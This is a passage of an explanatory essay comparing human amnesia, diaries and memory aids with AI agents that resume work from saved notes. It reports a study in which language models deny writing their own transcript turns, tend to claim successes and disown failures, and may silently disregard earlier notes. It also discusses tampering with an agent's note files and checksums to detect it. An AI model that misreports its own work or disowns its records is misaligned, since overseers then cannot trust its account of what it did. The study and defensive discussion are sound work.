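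Participants read eight entries from one year of their diary, usually the oldest year they had not reread. They began with the first long entry, then skipped ahead a month or two at a time to another long one. After each entry, they reported whether it described something they had always remembered, brought back something they had long forgotten, or described a seemingly memorable event that they were surprised not to recognise.

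Of the 36 participants, 29 (80%) had at least one surprising blank, and the average was 2.4 of the eight entries. One person had forgotten teaching a sister to ride a bike. Another did not remember a 17th birthday when the mother of a dead girlfriend had phoned. A third was surprised to read about being treated for depression, and would have answered "no" if asked about ever having been depressed.

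Many said afterwards that the entries were strange to read. "I could have been reading someone else's diary," one wrote. Another felt they were reading "something that someone else wrote". Out of context, these remarks sound like people disowning their own entries.

But the participants still accepted that they had written the diaries. They used "I" for the person in them, even when they no longer agreed with that person. One, who had kept the diary at 14, later wrote, "I was a monarchist. I'm not now, and it's embarrassing." Until they read the diary, they had believed they had never been one. The nearest thing to a denial came from someone who had written about chasing after a boy called Fred. They had no idea who he was and doubted that they had ever had a crush on him, but they questioned only whether the entry was true, not who wrote it.

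Lindsay and Read did not ask participants about authorship, so the evidence that people accepted the entries as their own is indirect. Participants had volunteered their own diaries and had good reason to think the entries were genuine. If a few convincing forgeries had been mixed in, the study might have found more doubt, or more misplaced trust. The researchers acknowledge that they had little control over which entries people read, and the researchers themselves did not find all of the "surprising" blanks surprising. The longer entries probably described more eventful days than average, so choosing them may have made the study underestimate how common blanks are.

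Like Wearing, the diarists assumed they would remember, or the gaps in their memory would not have surprised them. They gave up this assumption when it conflicted with what they had written. One person was amazed by how many people in the diary they could not remember, and wrote, "I thought I had a good memory–I've changed my mind."

The figures suggest that this was reasonable. If people are surprised to find that they can't remember about 30% of events that did happen (2.4 entries in eight), such a failure can reduce the odds that an event happened by at most a factor of about three. Someone who was 99% sure that their diary was accurate should still be about 97% sure after failing to remember an entry. This calculation assumes that the recorded events happened, which nobody checked.

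Rereading also brought memories back. In each study, 16 participants (84% of the group in Wales and 94% in Canada) reported recovering at least one long-forgotten memory. On average, this happened for 2.5 of the eight entries in the first study and 3.2 in the second. One woman remembered a serious romance that she had given up at 17 for a career. Ordinary readers can therefore recognize a diary entry as their own when it brings back details such as the dance and the cream rosebuds. Some of those memories may have been false, since people can imagine a scene as they read about it. Neither Wearing nor a resumed agent has even this imperfect check.

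### Models that deny their own turns

Language models sometimes deny writing text that they did write, even when the text is still in their context. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) showed models transcripts containing earlier assistant turns and asked them to answer "me" or "not me" to whether they had written those turns. Some turns were the model's own and others came from different models, but all appeared under the assistant role label.

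On transcripts from the SWE-bench software problems, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of who had written the turns, including for most of its own successful work. This resembles the low rate of "yes" answers in other self-recognition tests. Other models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, claimed successful attempts more often than failed ones.

People might tend to claim successes because they want to look good, but the models' answers can be explained without a motive. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models partly treated a question about authorship as one about responsibility or credit. The models may also have judged authorship by quality, as models did when picking their own text from a pair.

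Some preference for successes can even be correct. Suppose a model solves 80% of its problems, the other authors solve 50% of theirs, and half of the transcripts are the model's own. A successful transcript is then the model's own with probability

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.5} \approx 0.62$$

and a failed one with probability

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.5} \approx 0.29$$

A model given only the outcome would be right most often by claiming every success and disowning every failure. It would then disown the fifth of its own work that failed. The bias can therefore arise without vanity, but nobody has tested whether the models in the study reason this way.

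Stray formatting also affected the answers. When the evaluation software reloaded saved messages, it added hidden tags to those from GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to who had written the messages, and removing them substantially changed how often models answered "me". If the software that saves and reloads an agent's notes also leaves marks on them, the agent could disown a note because of marks added after it wrote the note.

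Wang and colleagues produced 17,835 ordinary transcripts of coding, other agent tasks and chat, and found that no model judged authorship reliably across settings. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best on the coding problems but close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 was better on chats and worse on coding. The results also depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers conclude that the models were using superficial cues and could not robustly recognize their own text.

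A model could also deny writing a turn because of what it contained. When earlier turns described seriously harmful actions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts, which was correct because it had written none of them. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts of the model's own harmful actions, so they could not tell whether it recognised that the turns were not its own or generally refused to be associated with bad behaviour. In one conversation, the same model rejected earlier replies as "not things I would actually say". It was inferring authorship from character, as a diarist might disown an old entry because they cannot imagine having held its views.

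A model that says "not me" too often may still be able to detect unfamiliar text. In a more controlled test, 14 models saw the same conversations and had to tell the original assistant turns from ones substituted from another source. Claude Opus 4.6, which had disowned nearly everything in the coding transcripts, did best with a score of 0.80. This means that, given a random substituted turn and a random original one, it would rate the substituted turn as more suspicious 80% of the time. The score doesn't depend on where the model draws the line between "me" and "not me", so the model may have disowned the coding transcripts because its criterion was too strict. But the two tests used different material, and a model can notice that a turn doesn't fit a conversation without recognising the other turns as its own.

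Models also rarely disowned earlier turns unless someone asked. When the researchers told them only to continue a conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only models that ever said an earlier turn was not theirs. A working agent usually gets a task rather than a question about authorship, so the rates from direct questions probably overstate how often it would openly disown its notes. It could still disregard a note without saying so.

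### What a resumed agent shares with each of them

A resumed agent has the same kind of memory gap as Wearing. The diarists remembered some days and forgot others, so not remembering an entry was weak evidence that they hadn't written it. A resumed agent remembers nothing about a note, whether it or another agent wrote it. The fraction in the formula is therefore 1, as it was for Wearing, and the missing memory is no evidence about who wrote the note.

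The agent would repeat his mistake only if it also relied on his weak premise, which for an agent would be "if I had done this, it would be in my context". This premise is sound within a single session, so an agent that finds no test run in its transcript can fairly conclude that it didn't run the tests. After a reset or compaction the premise fails, but nothing in the new context looks incomplete to the agent. It might then write "I have not run any tests" when an earlier session had run them all. A person who loses their memory at least has a body and surroundings that suggest a past, such as a chair they must have sat down in.

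This part of the cause is easy to remove in an agent. Wearing could not keep his amnesia in mind for longer than a minute or so, whereas developers can put a sentence about resets at the start of every session, where the model can refer to it throughout. A model also knows in general how agents work, and may reject the premise without being told. As long as the sentence is there, the model is more like William in this respect.

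Like the diarists, an agent compares a text with what it would say now. A note that an earlier session wrote under different instructions may seem out of character, as the monarchist's diary did. The diarists could check that impression against a familiar book in their own handwriting. Plain text has no handwriting, and style is weak evidence of authorship, so an agent needs a record of who saved the file.

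Neither comparison explains the denials that Wang and colleagues measured. The turns were in the models' context and labeled as their own, so a missing memory of an earlier session did not distinguish these cases. The answers varied with formatting, success and the type of task. Reminding a model that it forgets between sessions would probably do little to reduce these errors, but removing the stray tags did change its answers.

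The bias towards claiming successes could do the most damage to an agent's notes, because records of failure are often the most useful ones. Suppose a note from an earlier session reads, "Reinstalling the payment library did not fix the tests." An agent that takes this for someone else's clumsy work may reinstall the library again. It may also delete the line as unreliable, whereas Wearing only crossed out his old entries and left them on the page.

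To separate these causes, researchers could give resumed agents a mix of their own notes and another model's, covering both successes and failures, and tell half of the agents that they keep no memory between sessions. If agents disowned fewer of their own notes when told this, they had been relying on Wearing's premise. If they still disowned mainly the failures, they were mistakenly judging authorship by outcome.

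## How people with amnesia make memory aids work

Clive Wearing's diaries hardly helped him, because he couldn't use an entry about having just woken up to decide what to do next. Other people with severe amnesia use a notebook to keep appointments, hold jobs and post birthday cards on time. Much of the difference comes from what they write down and what leads them to look at it again.

### Why a diary can fail

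Someone who writes a dentist appointment in a diary still has to remember to check the diary that day. Psychologists use the term "prospective memory" for remembering to do something later. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke* (2025), a review, reports that 41% of stroke survivors have problems with prospective memory.

A person may also look at a reminder and not understand it. *Understanding the subjective experiences of memory concern and MCI diagnosis* quotes someone with fairly mild memory problems who invented associations to help remember names, but sometimes could not work out later what the association was. H.M. may have had the same difficulty, but worse. There is no evidence that he ever made or used reminders, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* suggests that he found his own entries hard to write and to understand later.

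Finally, the entry may be wrong. People often fill in a diary from memory, so it can be no more accurate than the memory it is supposed to support. *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia* raises this problem for therapies that use diaries, because a patient who rereads a mistaken entry may be rehearsing a false memory.

For a reminder to work, then, its owner has to write it, see it in time and understand it, and it has to be right. If these steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of four probabilities:

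$$P = p_{\text{written}} \times p_{\text{seen}} \times p_{\text{understood}} \times p_{\text{right}}$$

If each of the four steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works only about 66% of the time. Someone who keeps a perfect diary but opens it in time for only half of their appointments will get no help from it with the other half.

### What a working notebook contains

*Comprehensive Program of External Cuing to Enhance Procedural Memory*, by Kime, Lamb and Wilson, describes how a notebook helped a 24-year-old woman in Phoenix, Arizona, who had developed dense amnesia after prolonged seizures. Two weeks into a day programme, she still could not find the toilet.

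Her datebook had a page for each day, with appointments from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m., an "action record" for reminders and notes, and a summary at the bottom. Other sections held maps, her therapists' names, the purpose of each therapy session and instructions for using her watch. Staff later added sections for people she had talked to, letters she had written and films she had seen. Without a record of what they have done, someone who cannot remember posting a letter may well write it again.

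In training slides for clinicians, Bergquist (2020) suggests a similar division, with separate sections for things to do, a daily schedule, a log of what has happened, personal history and contacts. If the agent in the earlier example had kept plans apart from events, it would also have known whether its line about the payment tests was a result or a goal.

### JC's system

JC was a 20-year-old university student when an artery in his brain burst. When he entered rehabilitation, clinicians reported that he could not remember anything from one minute to the next. More than two decades later, he still scored 0 for delayed recall on a standard memory test, although his immediate recall and his memory of childhood and early adult life were normal. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* reports these scores and a scan showing damage only around the hippocampus.

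JC nevertheless learned to get around many of his problems with a combination of external aids. He developed this system gradually over ten years and was still refining it at the end. *Coping with amnesia* (Wilson, J.C. and Hughes, 1997) reconstructs its history from notes that JC, his aunt and his clinical psychologist kept over those years. JC is one of the three authors, but he could hardly have told the story from memory, so the account depended on written records, two sets of them kept by people without amnesia.

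Wilson (1996), in *A Practical Framework for Understanding Compensatory Behaviour*, used a long-term follow-up of people with memory impairments and found that age, the severity of the memory loss and other cognitive problems all predicted how they coped. JC's memory loss was very severe, but he had the advantages of being young and having limited damage. Someone who can still plan and reason can notice that an aid isn't working and change it. VJA, a patient in Sousa (2017), *Rehabilitation in severe memory deficit*, recalled more after repeating tasks but still needed constant monitoring by other people.

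### Learning a habit without remembering the lessons

People with amnesia can learn to use a notebook even though they will forget the lesson. This is possible because amnesia mainly damages declarative memory, which holds facts and events, and often spares procedural memory, which holds how to do things. H.M., for example, could still learn motor skills. A person can also learn, through repetition, to look in a notebook when a watch chimes.

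In 1989, McKay Sohlberg and Catherine Mateer proposed training people to use a memory notebook in three stages. Bergquist's slides give the goals of each stage. In the acquisition stage, the person learns the name, purpose and use of each section of the notebook. In the application stage, they use it for practical tasks in the clinic, with cues and feedback. In the adaptation stage, they use it in ordinary life. *Memory rehabilitation* (Gopi, Wilding and Madan, 2022) summarises how Sohlberg and Mateer tried this training with a 19-year-old man who had severe memory problems. After six months of intensive training, he could use the notebook on his own, needed little daily help and got more done at work, although his memory was still profoundly impaired.

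The separate stages matter because people with amnesia often learn something only in the form they practised. Elizabeth Glisky and Daniel Schacter taught patients computer terms by the method of vanishing cues. A patient read a definition next to part of the word, and the researchers removed a letter each time the patient got it right. Glisky and Schacter, in *Acquisition of Domain-Specific Knowledge in Patients with Organic Memory Disorders*, report that patients learned to operate a computer this way and could apply such training in a real job. But patients who had learned "loop" as the answer to "a repeated portion of a program" needed letter cues more often than healthy people when the researchers reworded the definition. Similarly, a person who has learned to open a notebook at a clinic table may not open it in the kitchen.

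Mistakes during training also hinder people with amnesia more than other people. Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson compared letting people guess a word from its first letters with telling them the word. Young adults, older adults and people with severe memory impairments all learned better without guessing, but the memory-impaired group benefited most. A wrong guess can leave a memory trace, and a person who doesn't remember the correction has no way to reject it. Gopi and colleagues note that the evidence for vanishing cues is less consistent, since a later experiment found the method no better than showing the answer after each guess.

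The woman with the datebook shows how long such a habit can take to form. Her watch chimed every hour to remind her to check the book, and therapists had her carry messages between them so that she had a reason to use it. She resisted the chime at first and was embarrassed to carry the book in public. In the first 21 days, she checked it after only 47.6% of the chimes, even with plenty of prompting. After 64 days in the programme, she managed a full week without missing a chime, and her recorded rate was still 100% at 4, 7 and 13 months after discharge.

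An hourly chime can be useful long before the habit is perfect. If she missed chimes independently of one another, a reminder that was on the page three chimes before an appointment would have had a good chance of being seen:

$$1 - (1 - 0.476)^3 \approx 0.86$$

The true figure was probably lower, because people tend to miss several chimes in a row, for instance when they leave the watch at home.

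Her perfect record also calls for some caution. At first, the researchers counted a check only if a member of staff or her mother had initialled it. After 33 days, she began to take over the initialling, so the later figures seem to rest largely on her own entries. Other evidence is more reliable. She sent her occupational therapist a birthday card in each of the two years after she left. On a test that involved carrying out tasks later, she took no notes the first time and scored 40%. By the end of the programme, she took notes and checked them without being told, and scored 90%, although she did not remember taking the test before.

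Her scores on ordinary memory tests barely changed, and she started the programme some 18 months after her seizures, so natural recovery is an unlikely explanation. It is less certain that procedural memory alone explains her improvement. With rhymes and photographs ("Dennis playing tennis"), she learned within four weeks to name the staff and other patients about 90% of the time, which suggests that she could still learn some facts. She had also already reached 80% on the second test, when her notes were incomplete, so familiarity with the test may have helped.

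### Prompts that someone else sends

A person who uses a pager doesn't have to remember to check it, as they would a notebook. NeuroPage sends written reminders to a small device at set times. An engineer in California whose son had suffered a head injury designed it with a neuropsychologist. Office staff enter the reminders and the schedule, so the user only has to read each message and act on it.

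Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2001), in *Reducing everyday memory and planning problems by means of a paging system*, tested a pager with 143 people aged 8 to 83. Most had had a head injury or a stroke, and all had problems with memory, planning, attention or organisation. After two weeks of baseline measurements, one group used the pager for seven weeks and then gave it back, while the other waited seven weeks before getting one. By comparing the two groups, the researchers could separate the pager's effect from improvement that would have happened anyway.

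Of those who completed the 16 weeks, more than 80% did significantly better with the pager at everyday tasks such as taking medication and keeping appointments. That figure excludes people who dropped out, some of whom may have found the pager no help. It also covers people with a wide range of problems, so it is weak evidence of how someone with amnesia as severe as JC's would do.

Most of those who improved were still doing better seven weeks after returning the pager. The messages may have taught them routines that they could then follow alone. Wilson, Emslie and colleagues (2005), in *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system*, analysed the 63 people with head injuries separately. As a group, they kept the improvement, but the 36 people who had had strokes did not. Some users therefore need the prompts to continue indefinitely.

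Phones have since replaced pagers. In *Google Calendar*, Baldwin and Powell (2014) worked with JA, a 43-year-old man with a severe brain injury who was at first very unwilling to use any memory aid. They asked what he believed about such aids and designed one with him. For six weeks, he received text alerts about three things he tended to forget, but none about three others. He forgot each of the first three less often. How often he forgot two of the others did not change, which is good evidence that the alerts themselves helped. The third did change, which suggests that something else may have contributed.

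The 2025 review likewise found that diaries, notebooks, phones and pagers helped people remember to do tasks, though one of its results for mobile phones came from only five participants. It also recommends a prompt that needs no device, which is to tie a task to something the person already does, as in "when I brush my teeth in the morning, then I will take my medications".

### A camera instead of a diary

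Hodges, Williams and colleagues (*SenseCam*, 2006) developed SenseCam at Microsoft Research. This small wearable camera takes several hundred pictures a day by itself. The record doesn't depend on what the user remembers to write down, so missed entries are much less likely.

In *The Use of a Wearable Camera, SenseCam, as a Pictorial Diary* (2007), Berry, Kapur and colleagues tested the camera with Mrs B, who had severe memory loss after limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain areas important for memory. She wore the camera at events and later watched the pictures in quick succession on a computer. For comparison, she used a written diary for other events. After viewing the pictures, she recalled about 80% of recent events, and she still remembered them 11 months later, after three months without looking at the pictures. With the diary, she recalled about 49% of an event, and nothing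 after a month without reading it.

The difference is large, but it comes from one person, Mrs B, and it is hard to tell whether she was remembering the events or the pictures of them. Berry, Browne and colleagues (2006) reported at a conference that she found seeing the images brought memories "flooding back". Feeling that one remembers an event is weak evidence of the memory's source, though her description suggests it may have been more than memory for photographs. *A Memorable Device*, by Laursen, describes a later brain-scanning experiment in which she recognised 90% of the pictures from an event she had reviewed in pictures and 50% from one she had reviewed in a diary. Practice with the pictures could produce much of that gap. Brain regions linked to personal memories were also more active for the events she had studied in pictures, which is somewhat better evidence that the images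 revived some memory of the events.

### Do patients believe what they have written?

There is little evidence about what people with amnesia do when an entry in a memory aid looks wrong. Researchers usually count how often people consult the aid or how many tasks they complete, and neither count answers this question.

The limited evidence suggests that people who use memory aids successfully mostly trust what they find in them. A memory-impaired person in *Embarking on a memory assessment* showed the interviewer a diary and said "this is my life". If the diary didn't mention picking up the grandchildren, that person didn't pick them up. Trusting a diary's omissions as well as its entries works only as long as everything important gets written down. The woman in Phoenix used to feel that she was in a dream and her life was not real. She later attributed her improvement partly to having "pictures,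 a journal, and a datebook to look back at", so she evidently accepted them as a record of her own past. She was also having psychotherapy about the feeling, which may have helped as much.

People with amnesia who trust their written notes can also hold beliefs that the notes don't explain. Undark's *Forgotten Not Gone* describes Angie, a project manager with amnesia who worked from extensive notes, colour-coded folders and a heavily annotated calendar. She could not have said what her projects were. She was sure that one colleague would "stab you in the back", but didn't know how she had come to believe this.

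There is much more evidence of patients forgetting or refusing to use a memory aid than of patients doubting what it says. Gopi and colleagues point out that people see no reason to use an aid until they know their memory is poor. Reports of doubt may be rare because most patients' notebooks are reliable, or because patients who doubt their notes stop using them and so don't appear in accounts of successful use. We can't tell from these cases which explanation is right.

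### Which of these conditions an agent meets

An agent doesn't need the months of practice, because its software can put the instruction to read the notes into every session, as Anthropic does with its memory tool. The reluctance that held back JA and the woman in Phoenix isn't an obstacle either. But an agent does need instructions that a reader with no background can understand. The Phoenix therapists wrote out nearly every task in steps, then ran trials to find where the steps were too vague. Developers could test a handoff note the same way by giving it to a fresh session before they rely on it.

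An agent has a prompt to check its notes at the start of a session but often has none later. A compacted summary is already in the context window, but the agent has to open a file to read it. An agent that reads "run the payment tests again after updating the library" in a file at the start may update the library hours later, when the line is far back in a crowded window or compaction has removed it. Unlike the patient with the watch, who had another chance every hour, this agent had only one. Software that showed the line again whenever the library changed would remind the agent when it needed to act, as NeuroPage did for its users.

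Making a timely record is easier for an agent than for a patient. Someone with amnesia who writes up the day in the evening has already forgotten the morning, whereas a model that summarises its session usually still has the session in its input. The summary can still leave things out, and a session that stops without warning may leave no final note. A log that the software writes as each command runs avoids both problems, much as SenseCam does. The log will show that the tests ran and what they returned, but not why the agent ran them, which an agent also needs to know to continue the work.

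Of the supports that people with amnesia rely on, outside checks are the one an agent is most likely to lack. JC had an aunt and a psychologist who kept their own notes, and the Phoenix patient's mother initialled her daughter's datebook. Clinicians expect this kind of help to continue. BrainLine's *Memory Compensations* lists other people among the memory aids, to review the system daily, give cues and step in when it fails. With an agent, the same model often writes the log, reads it and acts on it, and the user may look only at the finished work. Nobody else confirms the log entry about the payment tests unless a developer arranges it, and anyone with access to correct the file could also tamper with it. An agent can often run the tests again, though, which is an advantage over the patient, who could not go back to see whether she had really checked her datebook the day before.

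## Accepting a note as genuine and checking what it says

Someone who decides to rely on an old note, a decision called endorsement, is usually judging that the note is both authentic and accurate. It is authentic if it is the record they made, with nothing added or changed. One can be true without the other. An agent's log may contain the line "the payment tests pass" exactly as an earlier session wrote it, although the tests failed. Or a stranger may have added the line, and the tests may happen to pass.

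Let A mean that a note is authentic and R that it is right. Then

$$P(R) = P(R \mid A)\,P(A) + P(R \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose 99% of an agent's notes are authentic, and that authentic notes are right 90% of the time and altered ones 10%. A given note is then right about 89% of the time. Proving that nobody had altered the notes would raise this only to 90%, while halving the agent's own mistakes would raise it to about 94%. Authenticity matters more than in this calculation when someone has a reason to tamper, because they will make the change that does the most damage.

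### A word that nobody heard

In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), Risko, Kelly and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada secretly edited students' files to study how people decide whether a note is genuine. They played 72 students lists of about 20 unrelated words, which the students typed into a computer file. The researchers then switched off the screen for 30 seconds while the students counted backwards by sevens. When the file reappeared, the students used it to write down the words they had heard, and rated from 0% to 100% how sure they were that each word had been on the list. On the fourth and last list, a researcher added a word to the top or middle of the file during the counting.

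All 72 students copied the added word. Their confidence in it averaged 79% when it was in the middle of the list and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for the genuine words on the same list.

Copying a word was not the same as believing it. Of the 36 students who found the extra word at the top, 17 copied it but gave it a confidence of 0%, and so did two of the 36 who found it in the middle. The averages for everyone else can be worked out from these figures:

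$$\text{top: } \frac{36 \times 46\%}{19} \approx 87\% \qquad \text{middle: } \frac{36 \times 79\%}{34} \approx 84\%$$

So the word's position seems to have affected how many students rejected it outright, while the rest were about equally sure of it in either place. Some who rejected the word may have thought the task was to copy whatever the file contained, and copying also had no downside for them.

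Afterwards, the researchers said they might have added a word and asked the students which one it was. Of the students with the added word at the top, 53% picked it, compared with 28% of those with it in the middle. Guessing would have succeeded about 5% of the time. Many students therefore had some memory they could have used to spot the addition, but they didn't use it until asked.

Risko and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who save something to a file make less effort to remember it, so they have less to compare the file with. They also know this about themselves, so when an entry seems unfamiliar, they can assume they have forgotten it. That assumption is often reasonable, since most of the diarists Lindsay and Read studied were surprised by at least one entry they could not remember. Clive Wearing instead assumed that unfamiliar entries were not his, and rejected ones he had written.

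Trusting the file was also sensible in this experiment. The four lists contained 76 genuine words and one false one, so a student who accepted everything would have been right about 99% of the time. Trusting a file is risky only because tampering, unlike ordinary error, tends to affect the entries that matter.

In a later experiment, 120 students kept the file in view while judging words one at a time, which removed the temptation to copy without thinking. They accepted about 78% of the added words and 98% of the genuine ones. If these are the false-alarm and hit rates, the signal detection formulas give a d' of about 1.3 and a c of about −1.4. These values are rough because they come from group averages, but they suggest that the students could partly tell the words apart and had an extremely lax criterion for accepting them. Students who accepted an added word in the middle of the list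 took about half a second longer over it than other students took over a genuine word in the same position. This time, an added word's position made no clear difference to whether students noticed it, so the effect of position in the first experiment may have been small or due to chance.

### When the false entry becomes a memory

In two of the experiments, the students then had to answer from memory, without the file. In one, 40 students said whether each of a series of words had been on the final list. They said yes to 60% of the added words, 66% of the genuine ones and 2.5% of entirely new ones. The difference between added and genuine words was not statistically reliable. In the experiment with 120 students, the figures were about 48% for added words, 70% for genuine ones and 4% for new ones.

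Risko and colleagues describe this as the creation of a false memory, and it fits the source monitoring framework well. The students had seen the added word a minute or two earlier, when they read it in the file, and in the smaller experiment they had also written it out by hand. They mistakenly thought they had heard it on the original list. They also said yes to 40% of the words from the previous list, which suggests that many of them were judging by familiarity and unsure where the familiar words came from.

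In the larger experiment, 54% of the students who had accepted the word while looking at the file later claimed to remember it, compared with 26% of those who had rejected it. Accepting the word may have helped to fix it in memory. But people who say yes easily would do so on both tests, so the figures don't establish that it did.

An agent whose weights stay fixed cannot form a memory in this way, but when it resumes work it can copy an altered line from the file into its next summary. After that, correcting the original file will not remove the error from the summary.

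### What a warning changes

People become more careful once they know that someone has edited their records. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, used a similar procedure with five lists and added a word to each of the last two. They told participants about the first addition before presenting the final list. Among 32 students, acceptance of the added word fell from 94% to 72%. The students accepted all the genuine comparison words both before and after the warning.

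The second experiment had 160 participants, half of whom received no warning. Participants were to type only the words they believed they had seen, so copying the whole file would have broken the instructions. Before any warning, most people still typed the added word.

| Group | Typed the word added to list 4 | Typed the word added to list 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warned between the lists | 78% | 41% |
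| Not warned | 65% | 58% |

Acceptance of false entries fell by 37 percentage points in the warned group and by about 7 in the unwarned group, so the warning probably accounts for about 30 points. Trust in the genuine words did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have helped people tell false words from genuine ones rather than just making them suspicious of everything. Four in ten of the warned people still accepted a false entry within minutes of learning about an earlier one.

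Pereira and colleagues suggest that the warned participants either tried harder to remember the next list or relied more on their memory when checking the file. Both explanations require a memory of the original words. A resumed agent has none, so a bare warning that its notes may have been altered gives it no way to find the altered line. The agent can become more reluctant to accept its notes, but it will doubt the genuine lines as much as the false ones.

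Software can detect changes to the notes without the agent having to remember their contents. When a session ends, the software can compute a checksum, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes. Before the next session reads the notes, it can compute a new checksum and compare the two. It has to keep the first checksum out of reach of anyone who can edit the notes. The comparison detects only changes made after the session, so the checksums will still match if the earlier session wrote down a false claim from a misleading web page.

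### Altered diary entries

The Waterloo students were tested on a list of words after half a minute, but diary studies can test people's memory of events from their own lives after months. In 1986, the psychologists Craig Barclay and Henry Wellman reported a study in which people recorded everyday events and later had to tell their original records from altered or invented ones. The participants often accepted false records as their own.

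Merckelbach, Wessel and Horselenberg (1997), in *The Accuracy of Autobiographical Memory*, repeated the study on a small scale. Ten volunteers wrote down events of their choice for a week, and four months later took a surprise test that mixed their own records with several kinds of false ones. They again accepted the false records fairly often. Because this happened without pressure or suggestion, Merckelbach and colleagues conclude that memory of one's own life is intrinsically unreliable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from ten people. The error rate must also depend on the false records, since a real dinner with one detail changed is much harder to reject than a holiday that never took place.

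In another diary study, *Recollections of true and false autobiographical memories*, Conway, Collins and colleagues (1996) had two diarists record true and false events and thoughts for five months, and tested them seven months later. The diarists recognised most of the true entries. They usually re-experienced something of a true event when they recognised it, but a false entry they wrongly accepted felt only familiar or produced no particular feeling. They also made more mistakes about thoughts than about events, as one would expect if thoughts leave less detail about time and place.

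Recollection therefore gave the two diarists a way to catch some of the false entries. It helped them judge accuracy as well as authenticity, because the false entries in this study were in the diarists' own records, so knowing who wrote an entry would not have shown whether it was true. A resumed agent has only something like familiarity, in its low surprise at text in its own style. A false line from another copy of the same model would be just as unsurprising.

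### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to know and trusts his notes in this way. He wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, reads in his notebook that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as people who remember the address believe it even when they aren't thinking about it.

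"The Extended Mind" lists four features that distinguish Otto's notebook from writing that doesn't record its owner's beliefs. He always has it and regularly uses it, the information is easy to get at, and he automatically endorses what he reads. He also consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

The past-endorsement condition distinguishes Otto's own entry from a forged one. Suppose someone changes "53rd" to "54th" during the night. Otto still has the notebook with him, finds the address easily and accepts it without question. Only the past-endorsement condition fails, and he can't check it because he doesn't remember writing either version. He could examine the handwriting before trusting the entry, but then he would be treating it as evidence rather than endorsing it automatically.

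A defender of Clark and Chalmers can answer that the condition has to be true, but Otto doesn't have to be able to verify it. Nobody else can prove that their memories are untouched either, and we still think they have beliefs. This is a reasonable answer about what Otto believes, but it doesn't help him decide whether to walk to 54th Street.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure about the condition. They called its status arguable and wondered whether a person might acquire beliefs through memory tampering. Without the condition, the forged address would count as one of Otto's beliefs, but he would still go to the wrong street.

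The philosopher Kourken Michaelian objects to a different condition, automatic endorsement. In *Is External Memory Memory?* (2012), he argues that it describes human memory poorly, because people monitor what comes to mind and reject some of it. For example, the tenant remembers the wording of an email and then decides that it was only a draft. Michaelian concludes that external records do a different job from memory and are not a form of it.

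One reply is that people monitor their external records too. The 19 students who gave the added word a confidence of 0% did not endorse it automatically, even though it was in their own file. If Otto also paused over odd entries, his notebook would be more like memory on Michaelian's account. But the students checked the file against what they remembered, and Otto has little to check his notebook against except general knowledge. He might reject an entry placing the museum in the middle of the Hudson River, but he will not notice an error of one street.

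Like Otto, a resumed agent can't tell from memory whether it endorsed "the payment tests pass" in an earlier session, but unlike him, it can check the claim by running the tests. Whatever the truth about belief, Michaelian's picture is more useful for an agent, because a reader who treats a note as a document is more likely to look for other evidence than one who treats it as a memory.

### Rejecting one's own argument as a stranger's

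A note known to be genuine can still be wrong, and knowing that they wrote it may affect how carefully people check it. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by presenting people's own arguments to them as someone else's.

In the first experiment, 237 people recruited online solved five logic problems, choosing one of five answers to each and explaining their choice. They then saw the problems again and could change their answers. Each problem now came with a reminder of their own answer, along with an answer and explanation attributed to another participant. On the fourth problem, the answer and explanation attributed to the other participant were their own, and the reminder showed an answer they had not given. This was the correct answer for people who had been wrong, and the most common wrong answer for people who had been right.

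When the researchers explained the trick at the end, 53% said they had noticed it. Among the others, who apparently believed they were reading a stranger's argument, 56% rejected their own reasoning. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the figure was 58%.

| Own argument, presented as a stranger's | Rejected in experiment 1 | Rejected in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| For a wrong answer | 42 of 64 (66%) | 34 of 49 (69%) |
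| For the right answer | 18 of 44 (41%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |

People rejected more of the bad arguments than of the good ones, so they were not merely hostile to the supposed stranger. They had not been this selective while writing the arguments. In the second experiment, they first gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. On the problem that the researchers later tampered with, the people who did not notice the tampering had abandoned 20% of their wrong answers and 24% of their right ones while writing their arguments.

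If rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm, d' was about −0.1 when people wrote their arguments and about 0.7 when they read them as a stranger's. They also became much more willing to reject any answer, right or wrong.

The participants who missed the trick may have been paying little attention, as Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out. Those who noticed it had more often solved the problem correctly. But in the first experiment, only about a third of the people who said they had noticed could identify the right problem, so the researchers probably excluded many who had been fooled. Inattention also doesn't easily explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Someone who wasn't reading would have kept the answer credited to them at about the same rate whether it was right or wrong.

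A more serious problem is that the experiment changed two things at once. The researchers told participants that someone else had written the argument and that they themselves had given a different answer. People examine an argument more closely when they disagree with its conclusion, and Trouche and colleagues acknowledge this by predicting that people will judge others' arguments more harshly specifically when they disagree. The results therefore can't show how much of the effect came from attributing the argument to someone else. Researchers could test this by presenting a person's own argument as a stranger's while leaving their answer unchanged, so that the argument still supported it.

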